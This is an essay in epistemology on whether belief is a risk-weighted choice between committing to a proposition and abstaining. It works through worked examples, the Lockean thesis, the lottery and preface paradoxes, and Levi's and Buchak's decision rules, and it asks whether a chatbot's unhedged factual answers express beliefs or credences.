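# Belief as risk-weighted commitment to propositions, and whether language model assertions express beliefs or credences

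## Credence, outright belief and assertion

*Belief* (Mandelbaum and Ballarini 2025) defines belief as the attitude people have when they regard something as true. But confidence comes in degrees, and people regard many things as true without being certain of them. How the yes-or-no attitude relates to degrees of confidence is a central problem in epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge and belief. One approach treats believing as a kind of choice under risk. A thinker weighs how good it would be to be right against how bad it would be to be wrong, and takes a proposition to be true when the risk is worth taking. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, raise the problem in a new form because they produce flat, confident sentences by computing probabilities at every step.

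Suppose someone asks a chatbot in what year the Danish painter Vilhelm Hammershøi died, and it replies, without a hedge, "Hammershøi died in 1916." The model assigns a probability of 0.45 to 1916, 0.30 to 1915, 0.15 to 1918 and 0.10 to all other years combined. The answer is correct, but the model's total probability for the other years is 0.55. The reply might express a belief that Hammershøi died in 1916, a confidence of 45 per cent with the number left out, or no attitude at all.

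### Degrees of confidence and outright belief

A credence is a degree of confidence, from 0 to 1, in a proposition (roughly, what a sentence claims). An outright belief, which some philosophers call a full belief, is taking the proposition to be true rather than giving it a probability. In examples from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011), "I'm 70% sure I switched off the gas" reports a credence and "I think I switched off the gas" reports an outright belief.

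Credences can take any value on the scale, but on the traditional picture of outright belief, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief*, a person can only believe a proposition, disbelieve it (believe its negation) or suspend judgement. Suspending judgement seems to take more than having no belief either way. Someone who has never heard of Hammershøi has no belief about when he died, but it would be odd to say she suspends judgement about it. Friedman argues in *Suspended judgment* that suspension is, or at least involves, a genuine attitude. The counterpart of suspension in speech is abstention, which means declining to answer, for instance by saying "I don't know".

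The simplest way to connect the two kinds of state is to identify outright belief with credence 1. The encyclopedia's entry on formal representations reports three objections that Roorda made to this in 1995. First, I may fully believe both that Millard Fillmore was the 13th President of the United States and that he either was or was not a President, yet be more confident of the second. Second, a person with credence 1 in the Fillmore claim ought to accept a bet that pays one dollar if it is true and costs a million if it is false, but hardly anyone who believes the claim would take that bet. Third, on the standard rule for updating credences, a proposition with probability 1 keeps probability 1 whatever evidence comes in (as long as the evidence itself had some probability), so nobody could ever rationally give up a belief.

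### The Lockean thesis

A natural alternative to requiring certainty is the Lockean thesis, on which belief is credence above some lower threshold. Richard Foley named it in the early 1990s after some remarks of John Locke's. Silva (2024), in *The Lockean Thesis*, separates two easily confused claims of Foley's. The first is that to believe a proposition is just to be confident enough of it. The second is that believing a proposition is rational exactly when a sufficiently high confidence in it is rational. Philosophers usually put the threshold between one half and 1, but they disagree about where, and about whether it is the same for every person and occasion.

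If belief requires a credence above some threshold of a half or more, and the chatbot's credence that Hammershøi died in 1916 really is 0.45, then it does not believe that he did, even if it says so without hedging. Someone who thinks the reply expresses a belief has to say that the threshold is lower than most Lockeans suppose, that belief is not a matter of a threshold, or that 0.45 is not the model's credence.

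Expected utility, the standard measure of how good an uncertain option is, offers one way to explain why the threshold should sit in one place rather than another. A utility is a number for how much someone values an outcome. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. *Games, Beliefs and Credences* (Weatherson 2016) uses a small example in which one option has a utility of 4 if some condition holds and 0 if it does not, while the other has a utility of 1 either way. If the condition has probability 0.45, the first option's expected utility is 0.45 × 4 + 0.55 × 0 = 1.8, so it is better than the second. At a probability of 0.2, its expected utility is only 0.8, so the second is better. The two options are equally good at a probability of 0.25.

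The same sum applies to believing. Let R be the value of believing a truth and W the cost of believing a falsehood, both positive, and let suspending judgement be worth 0. For a thinker with credence p, the expected utility of believing is pR − (1 − p)W. This is above 0 exactly when

p > W / (R + W).

The threshold depends on how bad an error is (W) compared with how good a correct belief is (R). Carl Hempel, who proposed the idea in 1962, set both values at 1, which puts the threshold at a half. More recently, Kenny Easwaran and Kevin Dorst left the two values open and used the result to argue for the Lockean thesis. If two people set these values differently, they can share all their evidence and credences and still rationally differ in what they believe. In the encyclopedia's example, a thinker has a credence of 0.65. She should believe if R = 2 and W = 3, because the threshold is 0.6,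 but she should suspend judgment if R = 1 and W = 2, because the threshold is then about 0.67.

If we treat the reply in the Hammershøi case, for now, as such a choice, the formula makes committing to 1916 at a probability of 0.45 worthwhile only if the penalty for a mistake is less than about 0.82 times the reward for a correct answer. An ordinary quiz meets this condition if it awards a point for a right answer and deducts nothing for a wrong one. W is then 0, and any guess with some chance of being right is better than not answering.

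Expected utility averages over outcomes and does not separately account for how widely they are spread. A thinker who dislikes gambles as such might want to give the bad outcome more weight than its probability, and Lara Buchak's rule of risk-weighted expected utility permits this.

### The lottery and the preface

Any threshold for belief short of certainty faces two puzzles. Henry Kyburg published the first, the lottery paradox, in 1961. In a fair lottery with 100 tickets and exactly one winner, each ticket has a 0.99 probability of losing. A rule that permits belief in anything at least that probable therefore permits a person to believe, of each ticket, that it will lose. If a person who rationally believes several things may also rationally believe them all together, she may believe that every ticket will lose. But she knows that one will win, so she ends up believing a contradiction.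 Raising the threshold does not help, because the same problem arises in a large enough lottery. Kyburg rejected the step from the separate beliefs to the combined one.

Scoring a true belief as R and a false one as −W shows why a thinker who maximises expected utility ends up with inconsistent beliefs about the lottery. If she believes of each of the 100 tickets that it will lose, exactly 99 of her beliefs are true and one is false, so her total score is certain to be 99R − W. Unless W is at least 99 times R, she does better this way than by suspending judgement on every ticket.

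The preface paradox arises without a lottery or a numerical rule. In the preface to a 1952 textbook, the mathematician Raymond Wilder apologised for the book's errors. The 1982 reprint has three pages of corrections, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes*. In 1965 D. C. Makinson drew a paradox from Wilder's apology. Wilder rationally believed each statement in his book, but also that at least one of them was false. These beliefs cannot all be true. Small risks of error add up quickly. Silva points out that twelve independent claims, each with a probability of 0.9, have only about a 0.28 chance of all being true. The same arithmetic would apply to a chatbot's reply made of twelve such sentences, all unhedged.

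A common response is to reject the combining step, as Kyburg did. Weatherson objects that if the Lockean thesis were correct, rational people who knowingly believe A and believe B but do not believe "A and B" would be very common, because credences that follow this pattern are very common. He doubts that any such people exist.

### Assertion

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* defines asserting as claiming that something is the case, which distinguishes it from other things people do with the same words. Gottlob Frege distinguished judging a thought to be true from merely entertaining it, and he made a parallel distinction for speech. Someone who remarks "If it is raining, there will be umbrella salesmen in the street" says the words "it is raining" without asserting them. Guesses and conjectures also present something as true, but more weakly than assertions do.

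The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* describes assertion as the default use of a declarative sentence in English, and "Hammershøi died in 1916" has that form. "My guess would be 1916" would have been a different act. We can call the chatbot's reply a committed answer, meaning an unqualified answer given when other answers or "I don't know" were possible. The term describes the form of the reply and leaves open what, if anything, the reply expresses.

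People often assert things they are not certain of, and they sometimes hesitate to assert things that are very probable. *Full Belief and Loose Speech* (Moss 2019) observes that speakers routinely assert simple sentences while giving some credence to their being false. Moss compares this with saying that Jones arrived at 3:00 when he arrived a couple of minutes earlier. On her view, "Jones smokes" conveys that it is fairly close to certain that Jones smokes, so a probability of 0.45 would be far too low. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Epistemic Paradoxes* notes that we are reluctant to assert "This ticket is a losing ticket" before the draw, even when there are a million tickets. Most of us would readily assert it after hearing the result on the news, even though newsreaders sometimes misread numbers. Some philosophers take this as evidence that a speaker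 should assert only what she knows.

### How a language model produces an answer

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, describe a language model as a function that takes a sequence of tokens (words, parts of words or punctuation marks) and estimates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The network turns each input token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a series of layers, which refine them based on the surrounding tokens. It then computes a score for each candidate next token and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to 1.

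During training, the developers' software compares these probabilities with the token that came next in a text and adjusts the network to reduce the difference. To generate text, the software picks a token at random, weighted by the probabilities, appends it to the input and runs the model again. Given "Who directed Fight Club?", the model might produce "David" on one pass and "Fincher" on the next.

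So the probability of an answer longer than one token is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the tokens before it. Suppose the vocabulary splits 1916 into "191" and "6". If "191" has probability 0.9 where the year is due, and "6" has probability 0.5 after that, 1916 has probability 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. If the user asked the same question in a hundred separate conversations, a plain weighted lottery would give 1916 about 45 times and 1915 about 30 times, and the sentence could be equally flat each time, with no wording to distinguish the likelier year from the others.

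Strictly speaking, 0.45 is the probability that one string of characters follows another. Deciding whether it is also a degree of confidence about a painter's death takes further argument, and the answer depends partly on how researchers try to measure a model's confidence.

After a network has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further before releasing it, to make it useful as an assistant. This post-training typically uses examples of good replies and ratings or automatic scores of the replies the network generates, and it changes the network's probabilities. It can make "1916" more likely and "1915" less likely, or make "I'm not certain" more likely and both years less likely. A probability taken from a finished chatbot therefore reflects what its developers rewarded as well as the text it first learned from.

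### Calibration and AUROC

Whatever such numbers represent, researchers can check them against the facts, and they often use two measures. A set of probabilities is calibrated if the propositions that get 80 per cent are true 80 per cent of the time, and so on for every other level. If the chatbot is calibrated, about 45 in every hundred of its answers with a probability of 0.45 are correct. Calibration is a property of many answers together, so a model can be perfectly calibrated even if its numbers don't help anyone decide which answers to trust. This happens, for example, when a model is right on 60 per cent of questions and gives every answer a confidence of 0.6.

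AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures that missing ability. Here, it is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Suppose two correct answers have confidences of 0.9 and 0.45, and two wrong ones have 0.6 and 0.2. The correct answer has the higher confidence in three of the four possible pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, so the AUROC is 0.75. A perfect ranking scores 1, and the model that gives 0.6 to everything scores 0.5, no better than chance. Halving all the confidences would leave the AUROC unchanged but would generally change the calibration, so both figures are useful.

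Doing well on both would not show that a model has credences. Keeling and Street cite Stephanie Lin and colleagues, who note that a model could be calibrated simply by imitating a calibrated person.

### What belief is, and what a model's assertions show

The Hammershøi case combines two questions that are better treated separately. One is what belief is, a philosophical question that would arise even without chatbots. Foley reduced belief to confidence. Others hold that the two are distinct attitudes with different roles in our mental life, and a few would drop one of them. Richard Jeffrey suspected that the ordinary notion of belief had nothing of value left to offer once degrees of belief were available, and Terence Horgan has compared the theory of credences to alchemy.

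What a model's assertions show depends largely on empirical facts about how the sentences are produced and what they vary with. Keeling and Street think it at least plausible that language models have credences, but they find the current evidence inconclusive and warn that the usual ways of measuring credences might mislead even if models have them. Answering this empirical question would not settle what belief is, nor would a theory of belief answer it. A convinced Lockean about people could consistently hold that the reply "1916" expresses no belief, because the same random sampling might as easily have produced an unhedged "1915". An experimenter could establish that a model commits to an answer only when its probabilities are high and errors would do little harm, yet have no view on whether believing is a choice.

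## How risk-weighted utility selects a proposition

Weighing R against W treats believing as a kind of bet. The American pragmatist philosopher Isaac Levi developed this idea in a 1962 paper and in his book *Gambling with Truth* (1967). Someone who accepts an answer to a question may gain a true and informative belief or fall into error, and Levi thought she should decide whether to accept it by the same standards as any other risky choice.

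### Levi's gamble

Levi's 1962 paper *On the Seriousness of Mistakes* challenges the view that scientists accept hypotheses only in the sense of acting on them to achieve some objective. On that view, the harm from a mistake would always be practical, such as lost money or an injured patient. *A retrospective on Isaac Levi*, by Seidenfeld, reports Levi's reply that mistakes can also cause a cognitive loss, distinct from any economic, ethical or political one. On Levi's view, someone who wrongly believes that Hammershøi died in 1915 has lost something even if nothing practical depends on the date.

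In the 1967 theory a thinker starts with a question and a list of the most specific answers that interest her, exactly one of which is true. She can accept one of these, or a disjunction such as "1916 or 1915", or the disjunction of the whole list, which amounts to suspending judgement. Less specific answers are more likely to be true but less informative. Olsson (2006), in *Potential Answers*, gives the formula that balances the two. The thinker maximises

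Q(A) − qM(A),

where Q(A) is her credence in answer A, M(A) is (in the simplest case) the fraction of the listed answers that A leaves open, and q is her boldness, a number from 0 to 1.

In Olsson's example, a thinker considers what colour a liquid will be after a chemical reaction. Her credences are 0.9 for red, 0.09 for white and 0.01 for blue. With a boldness of 0.3, "red" scores 0.9 − 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.80 and "red or white" scores 0.99 − 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.79, so she accepts that it will be red. With the same evidence and credences but a boldness of 0.2, the scores are about 0.83 and 0.86, so she accepts only that it will be red or white.

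Seidenfeld describes a shortcut that gives the same results. The thinker divides her boldness by the number of specific answers, rejects every answer with a probability below that cutoff, and accepts the disjunction of the rest. At a boldness of 0.3 the cutoff is 0.1, which eliminates white and blue. At 0.2 it is about 0.067, and white survives. A thinker with a boldness of 0 never rejects anything, while one with a boldness of 1 rejects every answer that has less than an even share of the probability, so she may believe something only slightly more probable than an even share. If we list the answers in the Hammershøi case as 1916, 1915, 1918 and "some other year", the highest cutoff is 0.25, and even the boldest thinker accepts only "1916 or 1915".

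Levi's idea of full belief is stronger than most. A person who fully believes something is certain of it and no longer treats its falsehood as a serious possibility, although she may later find reasons to give the belief up. If she accepted "1916", she would stop giving 1915 any probability. In what follows, however, a thinker's credence in 1916 stays at 0.45 after she commits to it, and her commitment is separate from that credence.

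### The risk-neutral rule

If the only options are to commit to one proposition or abstain, expected utility again gives the threshold W / (R + W). Dorst, in *Lockeans Maximize Expected Accuracy*, derives the same threshold from the idea that rational beliefs are those a thinker expects to be most accurate. The accuracy of a set of beliefs is the sum of its members' scores, R for each true belief and −W for each false one. The thinker can therefore consider each proposition separately, as an "epistemic bet" that she should take when her credence is above the threshold. Dorst credits Easwaran with proving this first.

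The proof depends on letting the thinker adopt any set of beliefs, including an inconsistent one. Levi and Patrick Maher, who developed a similar theory, did not allow this. They required a person's beliefs to include everything that follows from them. Dorst thinks this requirement is the only reason they did not arrive at the Lockean thesis.

Dorst also argues that W must be larger than R if the two values are the same for every proposition. Someone who cared more about gaining truths than about avoiding errors would do best to believe both that a fair coin will land heads and that it will land tails, since she would be sure to gain one truth and make only one error. When W is larger than R, the threshold is above a half, but people often say they think something when its probability is lower than that, so Dorst lets R and W vary with the proposition and the context. Suppose Steve holds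 480 of the 1,000 tickets in a lottery and 520 other people hold one each. If someone asks "Who do you think will win?", the natural answer is Steve, although he will probably lose. Dorst's explanation is that asking the question makes it less bad to name the wrong winner. With R at 1, the threshold is 2/3 when W is 2, and it falls just below 0.48 when W falls to about 0.92. To keep anyone from believing both that Steve will win and that he will lose, Dorst requires R for each proposition to be smaller than W for the other. When the threshold for "Steve will win" falls just below 0.48, the threshold for "Steve will lose" must then be above 0.52.

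A threshold that can move this easily might seem to explain nothing, because we could fit any pattern of beliefs by choosing suitable thresholds. Dorst accepts that the Lockean thesis has very little content on its own once the threshold can vary. He replies that the purpose of an inquiry limits how R and W can vary, and that we can often tell the purpose from the question. Adding a risk function makes the worry stronger, because the function can vary too.

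### Buchak's rule

Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility allows for a dislike of risk as such by adding a risk function ρ (Buchak writes r) to the thinker's credences and utilities. Neth (2019), in *Measuring Belief and Risk Attitude*, sets the rule out. Rank the possible outcomes from worst to best, with utilities u₁ to uₙ, and let pⱼ be the probability of getting outcome j or something better. The value of the option is

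u₁ + ρ(p₂)(u₂ − u₁) + … + ρ(pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁).

The thinker is sure of getting at least the worst outcome, so she counts it in full. She then adds each improvement, weighted by ρ of the probability of getting at least that improvement. ρ must be continuous and strictly increasing, with ρ(0) = 0 and ρ(1) = 1. If ρ(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If ρ(p) = p², uncertain improvements get less weight than their probability, which makes the thinker risk-averse. If ρ(p) = √p, they get more weight than their probability, which makes her risk-seeking.

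In Neth's example, Alice and Bob both believe that a coin is fair and value money in the same way. Alice will pay up to 50 cents for a bet that pays a dollar on heads, but Bob will pay no more than 10 cents. In Buchak's theory, they differ only in their attitude to risk, since Bob assigns a weight of 0.1 to a probability of one half.

The best-known reason for wanting such a theory is the Allais paradox. Many people prefer a certain million dollars to a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of one million, a 10 per cent chance of five million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. The same people prefer a 10 per cent chance of five million to an 11 per cent chance of one million. No assignment of utilities to these amounts makes both preferences maximise expected utility, but both can maximise risk-weighted utility. Suppose nothing has utility 0, one million has utility 1 and five million has utility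 2, with ρ(p) = p². The first gamble is then worth 0.99² + 0.1² = 0.9901, slightly less than the certain million, which is worth 1. The 10 per cent chance of five million is worth 0.1² × 2 = 0.02, more than the 11 per cent chance of one million, which is worth 0.11² = 0.0121.

Committing to a proposition is a simple gamble of this sort. The worst outcome is −W, and there is a probability p of an improvement of R + W. So committing is worth

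−W + ρ(p)(R + W),

and it beats abstaining when ρ(p) > W / (R + W). If an error is three times as bad as a truth is good, the right-hand side is 0.75. A risk-neutral thinker then needs a credence above 0.75, while one with ρ(p) = p² needs a credence above √0.75, or about 0.866.

In the Hammershøi case, committing to 1916 at a credence of 0.45 was worthwhile for a risk-neutral thinker if W was less than about 0.82 times R. With ρ(p) = p², W must be less than about a quarter of R. With ρ(p) = √p, W can be up to twice R. If W is 0, even a very risk-averse thinker should guess, because ρ(0.45) is above 0 for every risk function.

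In *Can it be Rational to have Faith?*, Buchak (2012) applies similar ideas to faith. She says that an act takes a risk on a proposition when the person prefers the act if the proposition is true and some alternative if it is false. Telling a friend a secret takes a risk on her keeping it. One of the examples is a man deciding whether to become a monk. We can give becoming a monk a utility of 10 if God exists and 0 if not, and remaining a layman a utility of 1 either way. Without risk aversion, becoming a monk is the better choice if his credence that God exists is above 0.1. This choice has the same structure as committing to a proposition, with remaining a layman in the place of abstention.

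But faith, as Buchak describes it, also involves committing oneself without waiting for further evidence, and she leaves open whether having faith in something requires believing it. In other work, which Dorst cites, she argues that belief requires more than the kind of statistical evidence a lottery provides. So she might not accept risk-weighted utility as a theory of belief. No one seems to have defended the whole combination of Levi's gamble with Buchak's rule, though several authors have defended parts of it or similar views.

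### When attitudes to risk change the answer

Suppose several answers are equally informative, with the same R and the same W. The value of committing to any of them rises with ρ(p), which rises with p. So the most probable answer is always the best one, whatever the thinker's attitude to risk. Risk weighting only affects whether she commits at all, so she may be too cautious to commit to 1916, but she would not prefer 1915 under any risk function.

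This changes when some answers are more informative than others. Suppose someone wants to know when a parish church was finished. Her credence is 0.45 that it was in 1742, 0.75 that it was in the 1740s, and 0.98 that it was in the eighteenth century. A correct year is worth 4 to her, a correct decade 2, a correct century 1, and any false answer −2. The table gives the value of each answer under three risk functions.

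| Answer | Credence | R | ρ(p) = p | ρ(p) = p² | ρ(p) = √p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "In 1742" | 0.45 | 4 | 0.70 | −0.79 | **2.02** |
| "In the 1740s" | 0.75 | 2 | **1.00** | 0.25 | 1.46 |
| "In the eighteenth century" | 0.98 | 1 | 0.94 | **0.88** | 0.97 |

The risk-neutral thinker names the decade, the risk-averse thinker names the century, and the risk-seeking thinker names the year. All three have the same credences and values, and each could state her answer without hedging. A listener who took "in 1742" as a sign of high confidence in that year would therefore be mistaken.

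If the risk function is p^k, the decade is best only when k is between about 0.79 and 1.08, so a very slight aversion to risk is enough to move the thinker from the decade to the century. As k increases further, she would keep choosing the century, and she would prefer to say nothing only if k were above 20.

We can get the same three answers without a risk function. A risk-neutral thinker with these credences and rewards names the year if W is below 1, the decade if W is between 1 and about 2.26, and the century above that. So risk weighting is not the only explanation of why people with the same evidence might give answers of different precision.

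The example also treats all errors as equally bad, although saying 1742 when the right year is 1745 is a smaller mistake than being out by a hundred years. *Rationality and Belief* (1984), a dissertation that defends maximising expected cognitive utility, lets the penalty for a false belief depend on how close it is to the truth. Buchak's rule can do this too. Suppose a wrong year in the right decade has a utility of −0.5 instead of −2. Then "in 1742" has three possible outcomes, with utilities of −2, −0.5 and 4, and its value is −2 + ρ(0.75) × 1.5 + ρ(0.45) × 4.5. This is 1.15 for the risk-neutral thinker, who now prefers the year to the decade. It is about −0.25 for the thinker with ρ(p) = p², who still names the century.

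### Belief as a best guess

Dorst's treatment of Steve's lottery leads to the view that beliefs are best guesses. *A semantics for weak, question-sensitive belief* (Jovićević 2025) compares several versions of this view, using an urn with 45 blue marbles, 30 green, 15 red and 10 yellow. The probabilities of drawing each colour at random match those of the four answers about Hammershøi's death. A person may reasonably say she thinks the marble is blue when asked what colour it is, but she should say she thinks it is not blue when asked whether it is, because the probability that it is not blue is 0.55. On this view, a thinker could likewise believe that Hammershøi died in 1916 when the question is when he died, and believe that he did not when the question is whether he died in 1916. No fixed threshold allows this, and the risk-weighted account allows it only if R and W can change with the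 question, as Dorst says they do.

According to Jovićević, Holguín lets a thinker make any guess that does not leave out a more probable specific answer while including a less probable one. She could guess "blue" or "blue or green" but not "green". Under Jovićević's own, stricter rule, the thinker believes the most informative answer that is more than t times as probable as its equally informative rivals. If t is 1, she believes the marble is blue. If t is 1.5, she believes only that it is blue or green, because 0.45 is not more than 1.5 × 0.30.

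The version closest to a theory of risky choice comes from Dorst and Mandelkern, who score an answer by multiplying its probability by Jˢ. The exponent s is the fraction of the specific answers that the given answer rules out, and J, a number of at least 1, measures how much the guesser values informativeness. In the Hammershøi case, "1916" rules out three of the four specific answers and scores 0.45 × J^0.75, while "1916 or 1915" scores 0.75 × J^0.5. An answer that rules out nothing scores 1. "1916" is best when J is above about 7.7, and "1916 or 1915" is best when J is between about 2.1 and 7.7. When J is below about 1.5, ruling out nothing is best.

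This is the risk-neutral rule with particular values filled in. If we subtract 1 from every score, so that ruling out nothing is worth 0, then a false answer loses 1 (W) and a true one gains Jˢ − 1 (R). We could add a risk function by replacing the probability p with ρ(p), but some risk functions would make no detectable difference. If ρ(p) = p², the score becomes p²Jˢ, which ranks the answers as the original formula does with √J in place of J. A risk-averse guesser with a J of 10 would therefore choose the same answers as a risk-neutral guesser with a J of about 3.2, and both would say "1916 or 1915". Jovićević may be right to suggest that J describes an aspect of a person's mind that is independent of her attitude to risk, but we could not confirm this from guesses scored in this way.

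On the best-guess view, belief also requires less confidence than flat assertion does. Dorst thinks someone can believe it will rain because the chance is 70 per cent, but would not flatly assert it, since that requires being sure. Similarly, a person whose credence in 1916 is 0.45 might truly say "I think he died in 1916", but would claim too much by saying "He died in 1916". If so, the risk-weighted rule could be right about what she believes but wrong about when she should assert it without a hedge.

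### Other places to put the risk

Pettigrew (2021), in *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality*, points out that a theory can represent someone's attitude to risk either in her utilities or in the rule she uses to choose between options. The idea that such attitudes matter to belief goes back to William James, who described two competing aims, believing truth and avoiding error. For outright belief, the utilities can represent the attitude without a separate risk function. A person who worries more about error has a larger W, which raises her threshold.

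For credences, Pettigrew puts the attitude to risk into the rule, but only the rule for choosing first credences. Before a person has any evidence, she has no probabilities for calculating expected utility, so she has to choose her first credences by a rule that weights the better and worse cases directly. Pettigrew allows a wide range of weights, from cautious to adventurous. Once she has these credences, she uses an ordinary risk-neutral rule to decide how to respond to evidence. Two people who have read the same books about Hammershøi could then rationally have different credences in 1916, because they started from different ones.

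The risk-weighted account of belief, by contrast, takes the credences as given and applies the attitude to risk afterwards. Someone who combined it with Pettigrew's view would let caution affect her twice, first in setting her credences and then in deciding whether they were high enough for belief. This would be consistent, but she would need a reason for it. Pettigrew's earlier note, *Jamesian epistemology formalised* (2015), is closer to the risk-weighted account in one respect, because it is partly about norms for belief, disbelief and suspension of judgement. It also reconstructs James's two aims using a special decision rule.

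Babic, in *A Theory of Epistemic Risk*, builds the attitude to risk into the measure of accuracy for credences. A scoring rule gives a credence one penalty if the proposition is true and another if it is false. Babic calls the credence at which the two penalties are equal the risk-free credence, because a thinker who holds it knows how inaccurate she will be before she learns whether the proposition is true. This credence is 0.5 if the scoring rule treats both kinds of error alike, but may be different if it does not. The risk of any other credence is the area between the two penalty curves from the risk-free credence to that credence.

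With the most familiar scoring rule, the penalty for a credence p is (1 − p)² if the proposition is true and p² if it is false. The risk is then (p − 0.5)², which is 0.09 for a credence of 0.8 but only 0.0025 for a credence of 0.45. The inaccuracy the thinker expects is p(1 − p), so risk and expected inaccuracy always add up to 0.25. This is a simple case of Babic's main result, that their sum is constant. Risk in Babic's sense belongs to the credence rather than to the assertion. A credence of 0.45 in 1916 therefore carries almost no risk, even though the flat statement "He died in 1916" could still be a large gamble under the other theory.

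Babic also doubts that Buchak's separate risk function belongs in epistemology. The standard theory of epistemic utility treats a failure to maximise expected utility as irrational, whereas Buchak permits it. Her defence relies on cases such as the Allais paradox, where many people find preferences reasonable even though expected utility theory forbids them. It isn't clear that we have similar intuitions about purely cognitive choices. A defender of risk-weighted belief would have to find cases where caution about believing something seems reasonable and a larger W would not explain it just as well.

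### Separating risk attitude from error cost

It is hard to find such cases because many combinations of risk attitude and penalty for error can produce the same threshold. Suppose someone commits to a proposition whenever her credence is above 0.75 and abstains otherwise. She might be risk-neutral and regard an error as three times as bad as a truth is good (W = 3R). She would behave the same way if ρ(p) were p² and W were about 1.3 times R, or if ρ(p) were √p and W were about 6.5 times R. We can infer from her threshold only that ρ(0.75) = W / (R + W), and for any risk function some value of W makes this true. We can infer even less from a single decision to commit or abstain, because we learn only which side of the threshold her credence is on.

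Choices at several stakes can help. A quiz might award one point for a right answer and state a penalty for a wrong one. The next table shows the credence above which each of three people would answer. The first is risk-neutral and takes the points at face value. The second is risk-averse, with ρ(p) = p². The third is risk-neutral but dislikes errors, so a lost point matters to her about 2.4 times as much as a point gained.

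| Penalty for a wrong answer | Risk-neutral | Risk-averse, ρ(p) = p² | Risk-neutral, dislikes errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/9 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| 1/3 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

The risk-averse person and the one who dislikes errors have the same threshold when the penalty is one point, and they are almost impossible to tell apart when it is high. They differ most when the penalty is small, so a test that uses only severe penalties would distinguish them poorly.

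Even choices at several stakes do not identify a person's risk function without some assumption about utilities. If their dislike of errors could grow or shrink in any way as the penalty changed, it could have the same effect as any risk function. Neth's method, which deals with part of this problem, extends Frank Ramsey's 1920s proposal to measure people's degrees of belief by the bets they would accept. Ramsey's method works if people maximise expected utility. But it would assign Bob, who pays 10 cents for a bet that returns a dollar on heads, a credence of only 0.1 in heads, even though his betting odds also reflect his attitude to risk.

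To separate them, Neth starts with events whose probabilities we can find out independently. Suppose Bob doesn't mind which of four tickets carries a prize. Then he must think each ticket equally likely to win, whether or not he is averse to risk, because otherwise he would want the prize on a likelier ticket. The event that one of three particular tickets wins therefore has a probability of 0.75 for him. The next step is to find a certain reward that he values exactly as much as a gamble on that event. If the gamble pays off with utility b and otherwise gives w, and the certain reward has utility m, then

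ρ(0.75) = (m − w) / (b − w).

Repeating this with other lotteries gives ρ at as many points as we like. We can then infer Bob's credences in other events from his bets on them.

A commitment threshold is a special case of the same measurement. The gamble is to commit to the proposition, which is worth R if it is true and −W if it is false. The certain alternative is to abstain, which is worth 0, so the formula gives W / (R + W). But Neth assumes that we already know the person's utilities. Neth mentions, but does not develop, ways to work them out from comparisons between gambles, and leaves open the case in which we know nothing about them.

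That case is the usual one for belief. A person can trade dollars for lottery tickets, but nobody can offer her a certain benefit worth half as much as a true belief about Hammershøi, so it is hard to tell how much she values the truth. Assertions are easier to study because an experimenter can tell a person or a chatbot in advance how many points right and wrong answers are worth. But the results will separate caution about risk from a dislike of error only if the respondent values the points as the experimenter assumes.

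## Objections to belief as a risky choice

Buchak, in *Rational Faith and Justified Belief*, describes something close to the whole risk-weighted account, though she does not endorse it. She treats believing a proposition and not believing it as two acts, which a thinker chooses between by expected or risk-weighted utility. The values of these acts reflect only the aims of knowing the truth and avoiding error. In her example, a true belief about whether God exists is worth 0.9, a false one −0.1, and agnosticism 0.7. Subtracting 0.7 from each value sets agnosticism at 0 and makes R 0.2 and W 0.8. A risk-neutral thinker then needs a credence of 0.8 to believe that God exists, or to believe that God does not, while one with ρ(p) = p² needs about 0.89.

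Some objections to this view are specific to the risk function. Others apply to any view on which belief depends only on credences and values.

### Single beliefs or whole sets

In a fair lottery with ten tickets and one winner, a thinker with R = 1, W = 5 and ρ(p) = p² has credence 0.9 that ticket 1 will lose. Believing that it will lose is worth −5 + 0.81 × 6 = −0.14, so she should suspend judgement. The same is true of every other ticket, considered alone. But if she believes of all ten tickets that they will lose, exactly nine of her beliefs are true, and her total is certain to be 9 − 5 = 4. She should therefore believe all ten propositions if she chooses them together, even though they contradict her knowledge that one ticket will win.

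If she believes that each of k tickets will lose, her total is k if none of them wins and k − 6 if one does. The table shows the value of such sets of beliefs to her and to a risk-neutral thinker with the same R and W.

| Tickets she believes will lose | Risk-neutral value | Value with ρ(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | −0.14 |
| 2 | 0.8 | −0.16 |
| 3 | 1.2 | −0.06 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 0.16 |
| 7 | 2.8 | 1.54 |
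| 10 | 4.0 | 4.00 |

Risk-neutral values add up because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, but risk-weighted values do not, because ρ applies to the ranking of the total outcomes. The beliefs that ticket 1 will lose and that ticket 2 will lose cannot both be false, so holding one partly offsets the risk of holding the other. With all ten beliefs, the total is certain, so risk aversion does not lower its value.

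The difficulty also arises without a lottery. Suppose she considers ten unrelated propositions, each with a credence of 0.9. Believing any one of them alone is again worth −0.14, but believing all ten is worth about 0.99, because the proportion of errors is more predictable in a larger batch. Whether a risk-averse thinker should believe something about a painter's death could therefore depend on how many other subjects she is considering.

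Buchak suggests applying decision theory to an entire set of beliefs, so that the thinker can take account of contradictions between them. This settles what the thinker is choosing, but she can still choose a contradictory set. In the lottery, the contradictory set has the highest value. Ruling it out requires either a separate penalty for inconsistency or a restriction on which sets she may choose.

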